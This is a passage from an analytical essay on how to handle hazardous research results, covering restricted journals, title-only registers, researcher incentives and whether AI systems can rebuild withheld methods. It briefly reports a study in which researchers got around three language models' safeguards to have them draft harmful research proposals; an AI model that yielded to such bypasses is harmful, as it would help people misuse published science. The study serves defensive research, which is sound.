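Money might persuade some of those who remain. The Alignment Journal expects to pay $500 to $2,000 for a review, and its founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable because a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. But they note that most employees of government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories cannot accept payment. These employees are among the people most likely to have already passed a security check. The journal would let them direct the fee to a charity, though its founders admit this is a much weaker incentive.

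A restricted journal would also lose some of the ways an open journal can save effort. The Alignment Journal plans to announce submissions publicly so that interested researchers can volunteer as reviewers, and to let reviewers use language models freely. It is also considering buying reports from an outside AI reviewing service at $30 to $50 a paper. An editor could not publicly announce a hazardous manuscript or send it to another company's servers.

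Triage would reserve the few trusted experts for the papers that need them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that reviewers rate the likelihood of each risk on a list from 0 to 5, multiply each rating by a weight for its severity, and add up the results. If the average across reviewers exceeds a threshold, the paper goes to an expert panel, faces stricter conditions or is rejected. The result depends mostly on the weights. An unlikely disaster with a weight of 10 and a rating of 1 scores 10 points, the same as five nuisances that each have a weight of 1 and a rating of 2. Ordinary reviewers would also have read a hazardous paper before anyone flagged it, so a trusted editor would have to screen submissions first.

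### Errors that few people can find

Trail of Bits found the mistakes in Google's checking program because Google had published it. If a closed paper has 20 approved readers, only those 20 people can notice an error, and most of them will have no reason to repeat the work. The Alignment Journal tells its reviewers that a result loses much of its value to other researchers when they cannot easily reproduce it, a standard that counts against every paper in an infohazard journal.

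The journal could compensate by commissioning a replication before it accepts a paper. Navaie asks for at least one independent, hostile replication attempt for any major safety claim, and would choose some claims for outside verification by lottery, so that a laboratory cannot avoid it by presenting its strongest claims as less important. If the pilot is representative, a closed paper that passed such a test would have had more outside scrutiny at publication than most open alignment papers get. It would still miss the scrutiny that open papers can attract for years afterwards. The journal would therefore have to let its readers report errors, and it would have to publish any correction that changes the verdict on a paper, even if the paper stays closed.

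### Theft and inside knowledge

An infohazard journal would collect the papers that experts consider most dangerous, after other experts had confirmed that their methods work. This would make it an attractive target for theft. ECAISA has no rules on secure storage or on how to respond to a theft.

The journal could keep its papers on machines without a network connection and let people read them only in a supervised room. It could also leave each paper with its authors and store only the reviews and a hash commitment, though the reviews might themselves reveal the method. Such precautions slow down reviewing and exclude reviewers who cannot travel. They also protect only the archive, not the drafts that authors keep on their own computers. For the most hazardous results, the journal may do better to accept no deposit.

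Approved readers present a different problem, because they cannot unlearn what they have read. In ordinary peer review, a rival who reviews a paper gets a few months' advantage before it comes out, but here the advantage lasts as long as the restriction. Editors could exclude direct competitors and record who read what. Navaie proposes that authors disclose privileged access to models, data or computing power. A journal could similarly require its readers to declare that they had seen a closed paper whenever they published on the same subject.

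These measures may be enough for misuse hazards, since nobody expects the approved readers to commit the crime. They do little about acceleration, because the people qualified to review a result are also the people best able to exploit it, and excluding them would leave hardly anyone to review the paper. An infohazard journal therefore suits recipes for misuse much better than it suits general advances in AI.

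### When "hazard" means "embarrassment"

A company that dislikes a finding about its product has a reason to call the finding dangerous. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warned of such suppression "under the guise of best practices". ECAISA makes this harder because someone has to sign a threat model, and an outsider must also sign it for the more important claims. For example, it would be difficult to describe how criminals could exploit a finding that a chatbot gives poor pension advice.

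A weakness in a model's safeguards is a harder case, because disclosing it both embarrasses the company and helps attackers. The journal could require the company to publish the existence and severity of the weakness and withhold only the technique. It would also have to fix an ambiguity in ECAISA, which uses the same four levels to protect trade secrets. A log entry that reads "L2, model weights withheld" could mean that releasing the weights would endanger the public or that it would hurt the company's profits, so the entry should state the reason.

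Navaie proposes seven safeguards against gaming, including random checks that promised materials exist, hashes of released files and a public channel for reporting errors. Some of these work less well when the paper is closed. Outsiders cannot report errors in a text they have not seen, and whoever performs the random checks must first pass the vetting. Navaie concedes that a rich organisation could still produce convincing paperwork with no substance behind it. A company can also choose not to write up the finding, in which case it handles the matter under its internal policies, without involving a journal.

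### Who would go first?

A laboratory that adopts ECAISA alone pays for the documentation, the committee and the hostile replication while its competitors do not. Navaie describes this as a coordination failure and expects voluntary adoption to stall. The paper suggests three ways around it:

- Journals and conferences could make compliance a condition of acceptance.
- Funders could set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims.
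- Regulators and public purchasers could ask for the same evidence.

Navaie would start with the first two, because regulation takes too long. The extra work could shut out researchers without rich employers, so Navaie wants funders to pay for replications and computing time.

Authors meet a journal's conditions of acceptance because they want its name on their CVs. A new infohazard journal has no prestige, and few readers who could help build it. Funders look like the better starting point, since they can pay reviewers directly and tell grant holders that an accepted closed paper counts as a publication.

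### A journal that would publish dangerous ideas

*The Journal of Dangerous Ideas*, a half-joking essay by the founder of the journal *Seeds of Science*, proposes nearly the opposite, a journal that would invite people to look for ideas that threaten the world and would print most of them. The author found the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, which the philosophers Francesca Minerva, Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer founded in 2021, far too tame.

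The essay borrows Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a discovery that destroys the civilisation that makes it. The author accepts that the journal would lead people to discover more harmful ideas, but hopes that well-meaning people would discover a larger share of them. Publication would also remove surprise and give everyone a head start on defences, regulations and counter-arguments. And because people seldom explore harmful ideas systematically, some very good ideas may lie undiscovered among them.

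Commenters on the Alignment Forum mostly disagreed. One thought that obscurity protects society by keeping unwise ideas from unwise people, and another thought it very important that psychopaths usually aren't very clever. The hope about who discovers the ideas is also weak, because publication gives each idea to everyone, whoever found it. The argument about defences is better, but it depends on whether defenders can act on an idea faster than attackers.

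The author agreed that the journal was probably a bad idea and had no plans to found it. The essay still makes an exception for the most dangerous submissions, which would be kept secret after an initial screening and passed to "the appropriate authorities/experts". The author does not say who they would be, and asks who would watch them.

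## When does leaving out the details prevent harm?

Withholding a method keeps it from people who might misuse it, but also from people who could prevent the misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines which group gains more from publication. It sets aside benefits of openness other than security, such as economic growth and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing.

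### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication most helps people who are able to use a method but not to invent it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone." Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the method anyway or learned it from one another. It also does little for people who never read research, cannot follow it, or lack the money and skills to apply it. Who falls in the zone depends on which layers of the paper the authors release.

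Defenders also gain only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. A warning is redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse a technology and everybody has thought of it. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many people will work on a defence once they know of the problem, whether an effective defence exists, and how easily that defence spreads.

Software flaws do well on these counts because programmers can often repair one within weeks, and computers install the repair automatically. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He knew of no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and the locks in each building would have had to be changed by hand. Nuclear weapons do even worse, because knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters against an attack.

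Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They would exclude the common argument that publishing does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing, since every researcher could use it to justify publishing. Their rule suits a journal or conference, whose policy binds many authors. A single researcher who follows it while the rest of the field keeps publishing may give up the credit without preventing any harm.

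### Why misuse of AI is harder to repair than a software flaw

When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, it called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that partial publication was futile. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers often kept software flaws secret for only about a month, whereas OpenAI was waiting several months.

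The comparison assumes that defenders can use the time to fix something. Much misuse of AI exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which no company can replace with a software update.

Detecting AI-generated material solves only part of the problem. In tests of Grover, a model that could both write and detect fake news, articles that slipped past the detector were harder to catch afterward unless it was retrained on many of them. A detector for fake voices might have to monitor telephone calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

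Big technology companies have to defend their platforms against much of the misuse of AI research. They employ many AI researchers and may well discover a new method themselves, in which case attackers learn much more from its publication than the companies do. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws does.

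"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) relies on examples rather than a count of cases, and some of the examples are out of date. AI models now find flaws in software as well as imitate people, and defenders can patch those flaws. The analogy with computer security therefore fits some AI research better than it did in 2020. Repairs can still be slow, as they were for the flaws that Anthropic's model found.

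### An invented example of exposure

Whether withholding details helps depends on timing. Suppose a laboratory discovers a way around the safeguards of many AI models, and developers could repair the weakness if they understood it. Attackers can use the method from month *A*, and the repair is in place in month *D*. The public is exposed for *D* − *A* months, or not at all if the repair comes first. The numbers below are invented.

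| What the laboratory does | Attackers ready (*A*) | Repair in place (*D*) | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | Month 1 | Month 6 | 5 |
| Registers only the title | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 |
| Registers the title and gives vetted defenders the details | Month 12 | Month 9 | 0 |

When a repair is possible, withholding details shortens the public's exposure only if defenders still learn what they need to make the repair. Registering only the title delays attackers by 11 months but delays the repair by 12, so the public is exposed for a month longer than under full publication. If vetted defenders receive the details, the repair takes longer than under full publication because fewer people work on it, but it is still ready three months before the attackers are. Coordinated disclosure in computer security follows the same reasoning.

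Counting only the months of exposure leaves out the number of attackers. If full publication enabled 100 groups to attack and the title alone enabled only 10, exposure would total 500 group-months with full publication and 60 with the title alone, so registering only the title would look much better. It also looks better when no defence is possible, as with a virus that nobody can vaccinate against, because defenders have little to learn from the details and every month of delay helps. This also mattered when biologists argued over bird flu research. Registering only the title does worst when a repair exists and the likely attackers are a few skilled groups who will work out the method anyway.

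The least certain number in the table is the 12 months that attackers need after seeing the title. Google's withheld quantum circuits, for example, stayed secret for two months. If attackers needed only four months, and vetted defenders still took nine to finish the repair, the public would be exposed for five months, the same as under full publication.

### How much a title gives away

An astronomy experiment comes close to measuring this. In *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models*, Lin and Sie (2026) asked three leading language models to rebuild an unpublished method for estimating the full spectrum of distant icy objects from a few brightness measurements. The models worked first from the title, then with the abstract added, and finally with the methods section as well.

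Given only the title, all three models fell back on general-purpose statistics and produced physically meaningless results. With the abstract, all three found the central idea of describing each spectrum as a mixture of a few typical shapes. Their programs gave plausible averages but could also predict that an object reflected a negative amount of light. With the methods section, they produced working versions that overstated their accuracy. These versions lacked a statistical step that the manuscript did not describe, and its authors added a description before publication.

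Lin and Sie also had two smaller models propose 200 methods at each stage. They measured how far the technical terms in these proposals were from those of the real method, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). One model's distance fell from 0.68 with the title to 0.36 with the abstract and 0.16 with the methods section. The other's fell from 0.71 to 0.53 to 0.26. For the first model, the abstract reduced the distance more than the methods section did.

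The astronomy title named the problem but not the answer, so the result supports registering hazardous papers under titles that do the same. It also suggests that a register should not print abstracts, and that a reviewer's public summary would have to leave out the answer too. But the test covered one method in one field, and the models could not try their programs on real observations and revise them. Someone who can check each attempt automatically, as the people who matched Google's circuits could, will get further from the same title.

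*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this by giving AI agents the research question from a published machine-learning paper, along with the datasets and the measure of success, but not the experimental design or the findings. One task asked how a model's accuracy depends on where in a long text the relevant information appears, and the agent had to discover that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or the end. Even the best agent scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of its claims were right with how many of the paper's findings it recovered. Agents failed mostly at planning the research and drawing conclusions, and their scores varied a lot between runs. The models tested included GPT-5, which stronger models have since overtaken.

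A paper's reference list can reveal its idea too. Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, gave language models only the titles and abstracts of the works a paper cited and asked for five guesses at its central idea. Across 643 papers, individual models got 3% to 15% of their guesses right, depending on the model and the field. When four models reviewed each other's guesses and a tournament selected the best, the average share of correct guesses rose to 36%. Most of the improvement came from more correct guesses about the same papers. For about 40% of the machine-learning papers, at least one of the five guesses was right, whether the guesses came from the strongest single model or from all four.

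These figures may be too high. Other language models judged which guesses were right, and Chen and colleagues have not reported how often human readers would agree with those judgments. Most of the team work for a company developing an AI research system. Some of the papers may also have been in the models' training data, although the four models averaged 31% on papers that became public after 22 March 2026. A right guess is only an idea, and someone who makes five guesses doesn't know which one to pursue. A register entry could help them choose, because they could use its title to rule out some guesses. An entry would not normally include references, but authors who redact a paper should consider removing some of its references along with the method.

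### When AI systems can rebuild a method

Leaving out code used to mean weeks of work for a reader. How much protection it still offers depends on whether AI agents can do that work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, asking them to reproduce one central result from each. With the code, data and model weights available, the best agent succeeded on 41% of papers. Without the weights, the best rate was 27%, and without the code it was 15%.

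The three groups contained different papers, and those without code could also be harder to reproduce for other reasons, so missing code may not explain the whole difference. The 15% is probably lower than what a determined person could achieve with AI today, because Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest models and gave each agent only one attempt at each paper. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the computing time allowed, so most agents gave up with plenty left. However, even the agents without code could read the full paper, which a register or an infohazard journal would withhold from the public.

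Results of this kind become outdated quickly. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the best score on the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, where agents rerun a paper's released code, rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. The same survey reports that no agent had reproduced a physics paper from start to finish on another test, PRBench. Specialised training also helps. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model to replicate papers with the help of coding agents. It outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks not seen in its training, although an automated judge did the scoring.

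Defenders can also use AI to work out the method, but AI does less to speed up the spread of a repair. Suppose that in the invented example, defenders who saw only the title needed 12 months to work out the method and six to build and distribute the repair. If AI cut the first step to four months for both sides, attackers would be ready in month 4 and the repair in month 10, so the public would still be exposed for six months. The vetted defenders would still finish in month 9, because they had the details from the start and would gain nothing from faster reconstruction. The public's exposure in their case would rise from zero to five months. To stay ahead of attackers, they would have to build and distribute the repair faster.

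A register could test a title before publishing it by asking current AI systems to work out the method from the title alone and having someone who has read the paper check their answers. Lin and Sie propose a similar test for the opposite purpose, to show authors where a description is too thin for others to reproduce the work. If the models succeed, the title reveals too much. Even if they fail, the next year's models might succeed, so the register would have to repeat the test at each review date. By then the title would already be public, so if a model did reconstruct the method, it might be sensible to bring forward the repair or the release of the paper.

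### Harmful proposals from harmless papers

AI systems can also look for harmful uses in work that nobody thought of withholding. Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, collected 51 recent papers from ACL, the language-processing conference, on subjects such as information retrieval and bias in language models. They got around the safeguards of GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had each model turn every paper into one harmful research proposal, 153 in all. The same three models then rated every proposal from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness.

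Hashemi and colleagues report that all three models produced technically plausible and harmful proposals. The ratings only weakly support the claim about plausibility, because the models broadly agreed on how harmful the proposals were but not on whether they were feasible or sound. GPT-4.1 gave the highest overall scores and Gemini the lowest, and the researchers concluded that such models are not yet reliable judges of dual-use risk. Nobody carried out any of the proposals; the models only simulated that stage. The researchers also picked papers with a high potential for misuse, so their results cannot show how common the problem is.

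It is also unclear how much the papers contributed, since in a pilot, models wrote a harmful proposal in response to a question the researchers had written by hand. Even if the papers helped, neither a register nor a restricted journal would have caught them, because their authors had no reason to submit them as hazardous. Preventing this kind of misuse by withholding research would mean withholding a lot of ordinary work, so better safeguards in the models are a more proportionate remedy.

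### Should alignment researchers share their ideas?

Defenders and attackers are harder to tell apart when the feared harm is faster AI development. A finding about how to make AI systems safer may also help developers make them more powerful, and often the same companies do both. People in AI alignment disagree about whether to publish such findings.

Some researchers argue for sharing ideas only in private, with colleagues they trust. They think researchers must learn to align a superintelligent system before anyone builds one, so they judge an idea by whether it helps alignment more than it helps people build more capable AI. Far more people, with far more money, work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so an idea useful to both groups will mostly benefit the larger one. They worry about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because developers who understand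 a model better can also improve it. They also think discussing an idea can be harmful even after it is public, since not everyone has noticed it yet. They concede that alignment researchers have no proper infrastructure for sharing work privately.

Their critics answer with arithmetic. Suppose there are ten capability researchers for every safety researcher, all equally productive. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities work, it would speed up by only about 10%. Whatever their safety papers contribute to capabilities by accident should be smaller than that. If ending publication halved the pace of safety research, safety would lose far more than it gained. The 50% figure is illustrative and nobody has measured it, but the argument would still work with a much smaller loss.

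The averages could hide a few very consequential exceptions. The usual candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It came partly from alignment research, and OpenAI used it to build a popular assistant from models that had only continued text. Commenters disagree about how much it sped up the development of more powerful AI, since people working on products had strong reasons to develop something similar.

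The dispute over secrecy reflects a disagreement about how science advances. People who favour secrecy tend to think that most progress comes from a few compact ideas, such as Claude Shannon's theory of information, and that many others can apply such an idea once it is public. Their critics think that progress in machine learning comes from many contributions by people whom nobody could have identified in advance. If the experts of 2012 had shared their results only with each other, most of the people who later advanced the field might never have entered it. Sharing alignment research only within a small, trusted circle would shut out newcomers in the same way. Members of the circle would also rarely find out that they had withheld too much, because outsiders cannot build on or correct papers they have not read.

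The critics have the better case for most alignment papers, particularly speculative ones. Ideas for improving AI are plentiful, and developers ignore nearly all of them until an experiment shows that one works. Some critics would still withhold a tested trick that made training much cheaper, or share it within a research organisation before deciding whether to release it more widely. Registering only the title works poorly even for these results, because developers would learn from the entry that one of many untested ideas has worked.

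## What does a researcher lose by withholding a result or calling it dangerous?

A researcher can accept that a result is dangerous and still have good personal reasons to publish it. Hagendorff asked whether the reputation gained from an intriguing paper is worth the risk that others will turn its findings into a weapon. The author gets the reputation, while strangers bear most of the risk.

### What priority is worth

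Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it public first. A group that reports the same result a month later may have done equally good work, but reviewers may well reject its paper because the result is no longer new. Researchers call this being scooped, and it can happen to anyone who waits, whatever the reason.

Other rewards depend on publication too. A withheld paper collects few citations, which committees treat as a rough measure of influence. Universities look at candidates' papers when hiring, and funders want to know what the last grant produced before they award the next one. A researcher who withholds one paper can therefore lose a job offer or funding for the next project.

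How much an author loses depends on their career stage. Suppose one of the two bread dough researchers is a professor with a permanent post and 80 other papers, and the other is a doctoral student who has spent two years on this result alone. If they withhold it, the professor loses little, but the student has almost nothing to show an employer. Even if a register's staff promise to review the case in two years, that may be too late for her. Yet the professor will probably have more say in the decision. Staff at AI companies are in a different position because they often need their employer's approval to publish at all.

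### Mathematicians and the factoring algorithm

In *The Importance of Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo and Clifton (2019) described asking many mathematicians whether a number theorist who discovers a fast way to find the prime factors of large numbers should publish it, and if so, when, where and how. The discovery would break RSA, a widely used encryption method.

Chiodo and Clifton asked mathematicians what they would do if they found a way to break RSA encryption. A typical answer was that they would post it on arXiv immediately, because they had a right to publish any mathematics they did. When Chiodo and Clifton pressed them on the consequences, which could include the collapse of internet commerce, one replied, "Well, it's their fault for using RSA. It's not my problem."

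This evidence is anecdotal, since Chiodo and Clifton say that many mathematicians answered this way and some did not, but give no numbers. The algorithm was also hypothetical, so the mathematicians risked nothing by being defiant. Google's quantum computing group did withhold its circuits, but it published the estimate under the researchers' names, so they gave up much less than the number theorist would by staying silent.

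The mathematicians appealed to a right, not to their careers, so offering them credit for withholding results might not change their minds. Chiodo and Clifton think the main problem is a lack of education. In their experience, most mathematicians would hate to act unethically, but many do not realise that mathematics can do harm, and few have had any training in the subject. Kossak (2025), discussing the same attitude, asked whether mathematics attracts people who are insensitive to ethical issues or makes them insensitive.

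Chiodo and Clifton also pointed out that the excuse "If you don't do it, then someone else will" is logically equivalent to "If no one else does it, then you will", which sounds absurd when the task is building a nuclear bomb. Both versions assume that somebody will certainly do it. Usually we can say only that someone else might, and few people have the training to do advanced mathematics. The excuse is more plausible in machine learning, where many groups often work on the same problem.

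### What machine-learning researchers told a survey

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* provides better evidence about AI researchers. It reports a survey emailed to 3,030 people who had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of it. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had lower h-indexes, a measure of productivity and citations.

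One survey question was whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", described as a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing a piece of work. Of the respondents, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to prioritise it more.

Respondents also rated how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Each person rated three parts, chosen at random from seven, on a six-point scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". For a high-level description of the methods, 84% chose the strictest answer, compared with only 22% for the trained model. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

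If 59% supported review and 84% thought that the methods must always be described, at least 43% held both views (59 + 84 − 100). They may have pictured a review that ends in a warning or in withholding a trained model, but few can have pictured one that leaves the public with only a title. Agreeing that institutions should discuss the ethics of papers is also weak evidence of whether a researcher would give up a paper of their own.

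The same survey suggests that many researchers would accept a personal loss for a cause they cared about, or at least say they would. If their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in public. But employees can protest together. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against a military contract, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Someone who withholds a paper usually acts alone, and colleagues may never hear of it.

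Whoever ran a register would also need researchers' trust. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents gave scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations average scores above 2 for acting in the public interest. Respondents working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. A scientific society would probably receive more deposits than a defence ministry, even if the ministry could store them more securely.

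### A race between two groups

An example can show how large a reward for withholding would have to be. Two groups have independently found the same hazardous result, and neither knows what the other will do. The numbers are invented and represent one group's career reward.

| | The rival publishes | The rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The group publishes | 5 | 10 |
| The group withholds | 1 | 2 |

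The group scores higher by publishing, whatever its rival does. If the rival publishes, the group gets 5 points for publishing too and 1 for withholding and being scooped. If the rival withholds, the group gets 10 points for publishing alone and 2 for withholding too. Withholding therefore loses the group 4 points in the first case and 8 in the second, which is the case where withholding would keep the result secret.

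The two groups also wouldn't want to sign an agreement to withhold, because each earns 5 when both publish and only 2 when both withhold. Only the public would benefit from the agreement, and it has no say in whether they sign.

This changes if the researchers care about the harm. Suppose each group loses *h* points of satisfaction whenever the result becomes public, no matter who publishes it. Both groups now prefer joint silence to joint publication if 5 − *h* is less than 2, which means *h* is more than 3. But each would still be tempted to publish alone unless 10 − *h* is less than 2, which means *h* is more than 8. If *h* is between 3 and 8, the groups would agree to stay silent and then have a reason to break the agreement. If *h* is above 8, each will stay silent if it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to publish, it will publish as well, because the harm will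 happen anyway and publishing earns it 5 points instead of 1.

Now suppose that a group can register its result by title and earn a fixed credit, whatever its rival does. Leaving aside the researchers' concern about harm, registering beats publishing if the credit is above 5 when the rival publishes, or above 10 when the rival registers, since publishing alone still earns 10. With a credit of 8, each group would prefer to register if the other published and to publish if the other registered. One of them would therefore probably publish, and the other would get credit for registering a result that was no longer secret.

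With a clear rule about priority, a smaller reward would be enough to make registration worthwhile. Once the rival publishes, a group that has registered the same complete result has little reason to keep it closed, and can open the deposit at once to claim its share of the credit. If other scientists accepted that claim, publishing against a registered rival would earn 5 instead of 10, so registration would be the better choice if it earned more than 5. This depends on hiring committees and reviewers taking a sealed paper's date seriously, which they have little practice in doing.

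A high fixed credit would give groups with minor results a reason to call them hazardous. If every entry earned 11 points, a group with a harmless result worth 3 points as an ordinary paper would gain 8 by calling it hazardous. The credit therefore has to vary between results.

### Paying researchers to keep hazards private

One proposal is a monetary reward that varies with the danger. It comes from *Bad Information Hazard Disclosure for Effective Altruists (Bad I.D.E.A)*, which niplav, a contributor to the online forum of effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), posted with a co-author. They had spent four hours thinking about it and two discussing it, had not reviewed the literature, and offered the equations only as pointers.

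The researcher writes a description of the hazard, the longer the better, and sends only its hash to an organisation called Bad IDEA. If the hazard later becomes public, the researcher sends in the description. Bad IDEA checks it against the hash, estimates how dangerous the information is, and pays the researcher. It then deletes the description and the hash.

A researcher who does not want to wait can ask for an intermediate payment. The steps are the same, except that Bad IDEA deletes only the description and keeps the hash. Without this option, researchers would be paid only once the secret was out, and someone short of money might leak it anonymously. The drawback of intermediate payments is that the staff have to read hazards that are still secret.

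The reward depends on four quantities. It rises with the danger *d* and with the time *t* between discovery and payment. It falls with the number of people *n* who found the hazard, so that nobody profits from passing it around. It also rises with the probability *p* that someone else would have discovered it. Read in line with these aims, the formula is

payout = *d* × *t* / *n* + *p* × √*d*

Suppose a hazard has a danger of 100, its only discoverer kept it private for two years, and there was an even chance that someone else would find it. The payout is 100 × 2 / 1 + 0.5 × 10, or 205. For a hazard four times as dangerous, it is 810. The scheme therefore rewards people for looking for worse hazards, including ones that nobody would otherwise have found. More people would then know something dangerous, and any of them could leak it, lose it or change their mind about keeping it private.

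The paper's alternative formula is meant to address this problem by penalizing people who go looking for hazards. It subtracts (1 − *p*) × √*d* instead of adding *p* × √*d*, so the deduction is largest for ideas that nobody else would have found. But the deduction grows with the square root of the danger, while the main payment grows with the danger itself. For a hazard of danger 100 with a single discoverer and no chance that anybody else would find it, the deduction is 10 points, and the main payment exceeds that after about five weeks. For a danger of 10,000, it takes less than four days. These times depend on the units, but in any units the main payment exceeds the deduction soonest for the most dangerous ideas.

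They also considered letting the total payout grow with the number of independent discoveries, since an idea that several people find is evidently easy to find. But that would give researchers a reason to tip off friends, who could then claim to have discovered the idea themselves.

They raise many doubts about their own proposal. The danger of an idea and the differences between ideas are both hard to estimate. They suggest estimating danger roughly from the number of people who could do harm with an idea and how much harm they could do. Staff might remember what they read. Malicious people could come to Bad IDEA to recruit, and the scheme might draw attention to the whole concept of infohazards. They call some remedies unrealistic, including drugs that erase memories and AI systems trained to judge how bad a hazard is. AI judges seem more realistic now, although Hashemi and colleagues found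 that three language models disagreed about how feasible harmful proposals were.

The authors thought the idea's disadvantages probably outweighed its advantages in biosecurity, hence the name. They thought the opposite about AI capabilities research, because people in that field already post their infohazards on arXiv. They strongly discouraged anyone from acting on the idea alone.

Money would not replace everything a researcher gives up. A payment from Bad IDEA doesn't go on a CV, and the organisation deletes the hash once the hazard becomes public, which is when the researcher might want to prove priority. A register would keep that evidence. But tying either money or credit to how dangerous a result is will encourage people to look for dangerous results. An infohazard journal could avoid this by leaving the degree of danger out of its reviewers' public assessments. An excellent closed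 paper would then count as much as an excellent open one, and nobody would gain by exaggerating a result's danger.

### The cost of admitting a risk

Authors who decide to publish must still choose whether to mention the risk. A reviewer who reads that a method could help criminals may ask for changes, refer the paper to an ethics adviser or recommend rejection. Journalists may quote the admission without the rest of the paper. An author who leaves the risk out may avoid all of this, because reviewers often know less about the method than its author does and may not notice the risk themselves.

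Suppose, for illustration, that admitting a serious risk lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points, and that a reviewer discovering an undisclosed risk lowers it by 20. If reviewers notice one omission in ten, staying silent lowers the chance by an average of 2 points, compared with 5 for disclosure. Disclosure gives the paper a better chance only when reviewers notice more than one omission in four. A conference could reduce the penalty for disclosure, for example by promising never to reject a paper solely for admitting a risk, but it could hardly keep that promise for a paper that contains a complete recipe for misuse.

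In 2018 Brent Hecht, a Northwestern University professor who had co-written a proposal on harmful research in computer science, argued for publishing such work along with a discussion of what could reduce the harm. According to Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, this might include complementary technologies or policies. Researchers would lose far less than by withholding the work, because they would still get a publication and credit for being first. The discussion would also give defenders initial ideas for reducing the harm. If every paper had to include one, an author who was honest about the dangers would stand out less.

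In the same article, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security took the opposing view that researchers should withhold results in rare cases. Clark accepted that this would slow research but thought it was worthwhile. Scharre's example was a harmful finding that is hard to discover but easy to reproduce.

Publishing such a finding would help many people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", but these are also the results researchers would least want to withhold. A difficult discovery brings prestige, and an easy method brings citations because others can use it. Bad IDEA would also pay a smaller bonus for these results because nobody else was likely to find them, although its main payment would keep growing for as long as the secret lasted.

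NeurIPS tried something like Hecht's approach in 2020, when it first required authors to submit a statement on the impact of their work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that ethics advisers examined some papers and the conference rejected four on ethical grounds. Because the conference receives thousands of submissions, an author who admitted a risk that year was unlikely to have the paper rejected for it, though authors who hear about the four rejections may not realize how rare they were.

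Researchers can meet a requirement to discuss risks without revealing much about their own result. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for AI models that reason step by step, includes a completed conference checklist with an item on whether the paper discusses positive and negative impacts. *ThinkSafe* answers yes and lists dual use, models that refuse too many requests, and a false sense of security. These risks are real, but they apply to almost any method of safety training, so admitting them does not set a paper apart from its competitors. Under the checklist's instructions, researchers should say more when there is a "direct path" to a harmful application, but they decide for themselves whether the path is direct. The instructions also include possible remedies, such as restricting who can obtain a model or publishing a defence along with an attack.

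### When the warning is the achievement

Some researchers gain from talking about danger. Ball and Hackemann argued in *Position* (2026) that people working on AI alignment are unintentionally building tools for censors. Methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. The paper received an award at ICML in July 2026, according to their university, LMU (*The other side of AI safety*, 2026).

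Ball and Hackemann describe how a developer can control what a model says at three stages: by removing material from the training data, by training the finished model to prefer some answers, and by filtering questions and answers during use. They give examples from China, where, according to press reports, developers must prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private companies can use the same methods, and the paper cites Elon Musk's changes to his company's chatbot, Grok.

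To judge how easily someone could misuse a method, Ball and Hackemann consider the access, computing power and expertise it requires. *ThinkSafe* lists among its benefits that it needs less computing power and lowers the barriers to safety training, both of which would also help a censor. A researcher who applied these criteria to such a safety paper would have to present its main selling point as its main danger.

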